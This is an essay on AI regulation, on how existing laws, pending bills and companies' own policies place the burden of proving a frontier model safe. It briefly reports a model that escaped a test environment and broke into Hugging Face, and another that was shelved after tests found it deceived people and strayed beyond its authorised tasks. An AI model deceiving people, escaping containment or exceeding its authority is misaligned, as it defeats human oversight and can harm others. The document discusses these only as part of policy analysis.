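Sometimes the risk comes from many AI systems together, not from any single model. Vredenburgh compares the gradual spread of AI through government, business and the armed forces to the years before a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash in reserve, but each could still borrow from the others, so the system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. A regulator who examined AI systems one at a time could miss a similar weakness.

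One remedy is to limit the total risk from the whole series of models. If the limit were 1%, a hundred models at 0.01% each would reach it. But the 101st model would look as harmless as the rest, and by then people would have survived the first hundred. Someone who considers only future risks would see little reason to count the earlier ones, and could keep restarting the total. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the long term, given their record on climate change. The alternative may be to wait for an accident that frightens people into a ban. She adds that a regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be using the victims as a means to an end.

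### When may a government restrict developers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose licences for AI development, but their reasons differ from Andreessen's. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they support several kinds of regulation, including transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. But they think a government in a free society shouldn't restrict what people do because of a controversial belief that others could reasonably refuse to accept. They would also reject the expected-cost calculation, because nobody has the similar past cases or precise model needed to estimate the probability.

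They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. That comparison supports doing the research before going ahead with development, because observing an asteroid doesn't bring it any closer, while building a more capable AI to see what it does might cause the disaster.

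The argument from freedom has a similar weakness. A developer whose system might kill people also imposes on them the controversial belief that the system is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that governments have a long record of abusing their powers, while AI has no record of taking over. That is a reason to limit regulators' powers, but it doesn't give developers a right to impose the risk.

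Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of licences. Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm from any source. Hospitals could improve their computer security, for example, and companies that make DNA could screen their orders. These measures would help whether or not AI became superintelligent. But they admit that other resilience measures, such as encouraging the release of open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously for now and change course if AI developed differently than they expect. To follow this approach, policymakers have to judge how likely superintelligence is, so they can't avoid probabilities altogether.

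In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right but want a stronger justification for it than for other rules. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unexpected abilities may justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products. They fear that approval rules would keep expanding, because rivals can match the leading models within months and governments would need ever more control to prevent this. As a warning, they cite encryption software, which the American government once restricted because it might help criminals, and which later made online banking possible. But the government eventually lifted those restrictions, so this presumption of danger was at least reversible.

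Rules that don't bind everyone can also help less careful developers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is an ordinary tool but partly agrees with their policies, arguing that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Suppose a careful company's system carries a 2% risk if it builds now and 0.5% if it waits, while a careless rival's system carries 10%. If the delay gives the rival more than about a 16% chance of finishing first, waiting increases the total risk. A rule that binds both companies avoids this problem, but it requires an international agreement if they are in different countries.

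### Approval beforehand or payment afterwards

An approval system requires a developer to produce evidence of safety before anything goes wrong. Liability lets the developer go ahead but makes it pay for any harm it causes, so officials don't need to predict which systems will be harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than judging risks in advance, though courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work.

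Liability works badly for very large harms because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion builds a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $100 million, so liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Liability for human extinction would deter no one, because no court would be left to enforce it.

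*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) examines a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to deal with this. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system caused a smaller harm of a kind associated with catastrophic risk. If such harms were 1,000 times as common as a trillion-dollar disaster, an extra $1 billion for each would make developers pay the disaster's full expected cost. If they were only 50 times as common, each penalty would have to be $20 billion, more than the company in the example is worth. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the American constitution. Suitable smaller harms may also be hard to find.

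As an alternative, the paper proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers in advance. A developer would then pay for the risk whether or not the disaster happened. But somebody has to estimate the risk to set the charge, and neither a government nor a company could pay for extinction.

Nuclear power liability rules offer a model for disasters after which courts and insurers can still function. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends making AI developers alone liable for certain catastrophes, even without fault, but only up to a fixed limit. A company's wealth already limits what it can pay, so a legal limit need not make it more careless, and insurers are more willing to cover a risk that has a ceiling.

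A government can also combine the two approaches. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the law treat uncontrollable AGI as abnormally dangerous unless its developer has made a case for its safety. Developers could then reduce their liability by producing evidence of safety, and regulation would cover the dangers that liability fails to deter. An irreversible catastrophe is one of those dangers. Liability can make it less likely by punishing smaller failures, but only if those come first.

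## Who carries the burden under current laws and company rules?

No American or European law in force in December 2026 makes an AI developer convince a regulator that a new model is safe before releasing it. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the risk of losing if the evidence is unclear. Developers now carry much of the duty, because they have to test their models and report the results, but they carry little of the risk, because they can usually go ahead even if the tests are inconclusive.

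To see where a rule puts the practical burden of proof, it helps to ask who must produce the evidence, what standard it must meet, which step must wait for it, and what happens if the evidence is unclear. The last question matters a great deal for AI because informed estimates of the danger differ widely.

### Laws that require testing and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act reverses the burden of proof only on the question of which duties a developer has. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the extra duties apply if it can't support the argument well enough.

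Those duties are to test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model from theft. They took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release a model. But if the Commission's own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict or recall a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

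A substantiated concern is much easier to show than a likely disaster. If careful tests left open a 10% chance of catastrophe, the Commission would have a good case for acting. But by then the model might have been on sale for months.

Companies can sign the EU's *Code of Practice* for these models (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act, but the Code goes further than the Act. Signatories decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for what their tests might miss, and go ahead only if the risk is within the limit. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The margin makes doubt count against release more explicitly than any other rule discussed in this section. However, each company sets its own limit, so a company that tolerates more risk can comply with weaker evidence.

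California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mostly on disclosure. Since January 2026 it has covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places more duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must publish a summary of their risk assessment by the time they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

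Suppose a developer honestly estimates that a model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, publishes the figure and releases the model. The developer has not broken SB 53 if its own framework allows that risk. The law doesn't block a release because the evidence is unclear, either. It does give the public a chance to object, and it stops a company from quietly applying a different standard from the one it promised.

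An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. According to the *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written for a state assembly committee, the bill would have required risk assessments and reasonable safeguards before release, along with outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, though he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

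New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to look more like SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

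Even the bans would have left the public bearing most of the risk when the evidence was uncertain, because a state would have had to persuade a court that a model's risk was "unreasonable" before it could punish the developer for releasing it. But the bans would have let a state act on the danger itself, whereas under SB 53 it can act only when a company fails to report truthfully or follow its own framework.

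### Federal control without a statute

Federal officials have already stopped AI models without a law written for that purpose. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities had alarmed it. Lieu's bill would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that federal action has relied on powers not designed for advanced AI, with "no due process for the affected company". It wants Congress to replace those powers.

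In June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's framework as de facto licensing. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. If companies in practice wait for approval, they bear the risk when the evidence is unclear. But outsiders can't judge whether the government asks for too much or too little while its standard is secret.

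Leading companies have also made public commitments. On 29 September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems far beyond human ability. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

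Outside auditors could make it harder for a company to ignore bad results. But when an auditor can't tell whether a model is safe, a voluntary agreement leaves the company to decide what happens next. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups had warned the Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would not be enough without binding rules. They asked for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently", and for standards set by the government.

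### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on advanced AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills place the burden of proof quite differently, though.

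Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the system for new medicines. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. If the evidence were unclear and the regulator withheld approval, the model would stay unreleased.

Even a licensing law doesn't always put the burden on the applicant. Under the 1938 drug law, an application was in effect approved if officials didn't decide within 60 days. Who carries the burden under MONITOR would depend largely on whether its regulator had a similar deadline and what happened when it passed.

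The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, inside the company or outside. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should "be able to show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use, according to Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

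That demands evidence from developers, but the government would do much of the testing. This addresses one of the problems discussed in the last section, that a company has a reason to present weak evidence as strong. The government would need enough skilled evaluators to find what the company might miss. The emergency power to halt a model puts the burden on officials instead, since they could use it only against a "serious and immediate danger".

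Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. It relies on independent organisations to check them, and Hashim and colleagues say it contains no binding federal safety standards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes an earlier version, which she introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July. That version included fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the risk were in doubt, the developer could carry on unless there was an emergency order.

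As introduced in July, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition gives no probability, so officials would have to decide whether a 0.1% chance is material, and a developer could argue that it isn't. The harm must also come from a single incident. If people lost control gradually, as in Vredenburgh's comparison with the years before a financial crisis, there might never be such an incident.

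The July version would have required reports of more incidents than officials could act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on it, notes that developers would have had to report serious incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and that three of the four kinds of incident needn't involve any harm. But the government could have intervened only for large events. Reports of near misses could still help, as they did with nuclear reactors, if somebody used them to correct the estimates for later steps.

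The House sent the July bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still there according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision.

The bills also differ in timing. MONITOR would require approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally. Lieu's office says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the incident that Robins counts among the warning shots. A check before release would come too late to prevent an accident like that, and even a check before internal use might come too late if the testing itself gives the model the opportunity.

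The SAFE AI Act would apply earliest in the development process. Officials could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let officials ban fully automated AI research. Most of the law would take effect after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the new duties would not apply to developers until July 2028. The emergency power would begin almost at once.

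None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a change from June, when Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace three state laws on advanced AI developers. If a federal law overrides state laws, its standard for the burden of proof applies in every state.

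### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require the government to prove its case in court before it could stop a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

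Independent evaluators would examine each company and its models periodically. The company could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

Commerce would then have to ask a federal court for an order. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce would present its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

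Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Suppose blocking a model for three months would cost $5 billion, and releasing it now has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of damage that the delay would prevent. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the delay is worth its cost. The danger does enter the judge's decision, because Commerce has to prove it to get an order at all. But the draft explicitly lists only the cost of blocking the model as something to weigh.

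A judge could find a well-supported 10% risk sufficient, because the draft requires a risk and not a certain disaster. But if experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, as in the last section's example, Commerce has failed to prove its case and the release goes ahead. The word "imminent" may be an even bigger obstacle, because a model that might become dangerous only after a year of wider use could also pass.

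Critics also objected that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that Commerce could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. LawAI's Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on advanced AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make blocking a model harder than it is now. Hashim agreed with much of this but, on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, still preferred the draft to the July FRONTIER Act.

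An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as "sensible policies" that the company had been recommending since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

Anthropic has an understandable reason for wanting judges involved. The government had already used an export law against its models, and Hashim reads the draft as an attempt by the company to protect itself from a capricious administration. Requiring officials to go to court first would limit that kind of abuse, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency. A law could instead let officials issue a short emergency order and give the developer a quick hearing afterwards, with the model switched off until the judge decided.

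### Amodei's proposals

A month after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. He also proposed that the government be able to block risky training, whereas most of the other rules cover release, a later step. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

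A fixed wait gives evaluators time to find problems before the stronger model starts speeding up the next round of development, but it doesn't require anyone to prove anything. If the evaluators are still unsure on the ninetieth day, another part of the law has to determine whether the company may go ahead. The bills in Congress involve the same choice of default.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and long safety reports more easily than new rivals can. SB 53 partly addresses it by reserving its fuller duties for companies with high revenue. The same worry applies to the administration's own unpublished framework, since a company with good contacts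 in Washington can find out what officials want and a newcomer may not. A rule that suits Anthropic could still reduce the risk. Judging that would require looking at what each requirement costs a small developer and what danger it removes.

### What companies require of themselves

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that its policy required them. The policy at the time required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out this danger, as it had for every earlier model.

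One test shows why the result was unclear. Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored about 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. That was a large improvement, but writing a better plan doesn't prove that someone could acquire the weapon. Under a rule that required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released the model with its ordinary protections.

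Anthropic did release the model, with tighter security against theft and with filters for dangerous requests and answers. Because of the doubt, the company spent some money and accepted some inconvenience, and its users had some questions refused, but it didn't have to give up the product. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when it applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Companies find it much easier to give safety the benefit of the doubt when that means adding a filter than when it means cancelling a model.

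Anthropic's later policy reflects this difference. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to stop training or release if it lacked the safeguards a model required. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) no longer commits the company to stopping regardless of what other developers do, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now has to publish a plan for improving safety and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It promises to delay development only if it thinks that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

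A report on risks resembles what Redwood Research recommended in place of safety cases. But Anthropic weakened its promise to stop just as the requirement to produce evidence became more demanding. It argued that one careful company achieves little by stopping while others continue, which is the careless-rival problem from the last section. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had similarly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

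Company rules can still block a product. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

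The decision is good evidence that a leading company will accept a real commercial loss after a bad test result, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do after an unclear one. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed a problem, so OpenAI would have had a reason to stop even under a rule that presumed safety. The tests of Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive, so Anthropic's decision depended on its policy.

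SB 53 gives these private rules some legal force, because a large developer in California has to follow the framework it publishes. The developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law can therefore punish a company for breaking its own rule about how to treat unclear evidence, but it can't stop the company from weakening the rule first.

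### Where each rule puts the burden

| Rule and status | Who produces evidence | Standard | Step that waits | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developer; the Commission can also test | Assess and reduce systemic risks | None needs approval | Release goes ahead; the Commission can act on a substantiated concern |
| SB 53 (in force) | Developer | Its own published framework | Release waits for a published summary | Release goes ahead if the framework allows it |
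| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Its own published safety plan | None needs approval | Release goes ahead if the plan allows it |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developer and independent checkers | Regulator's approval | Release | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer and government evaluators | Government safety standards | Internal use and release | Commerce Secretary decides whether to block |
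| FRONTIER Act (bill; July text for emergency orders) | Developer and independent checkers | No binding federal safety standard | None needs approval | Developer carries on unless Commerce issues an order |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked) | Government, to stop a model | Imminent risk, shown to a court | The government's order | Release goes ahead |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Company and its auditor | Minimum standards due January 2027 | None is binding | Company decides |
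| Anthropic's policy in May 2025 | Anthropic | Clearly rule out the dangerous ability | Release with ordinary safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its own alignment standards | Release | Company decides |
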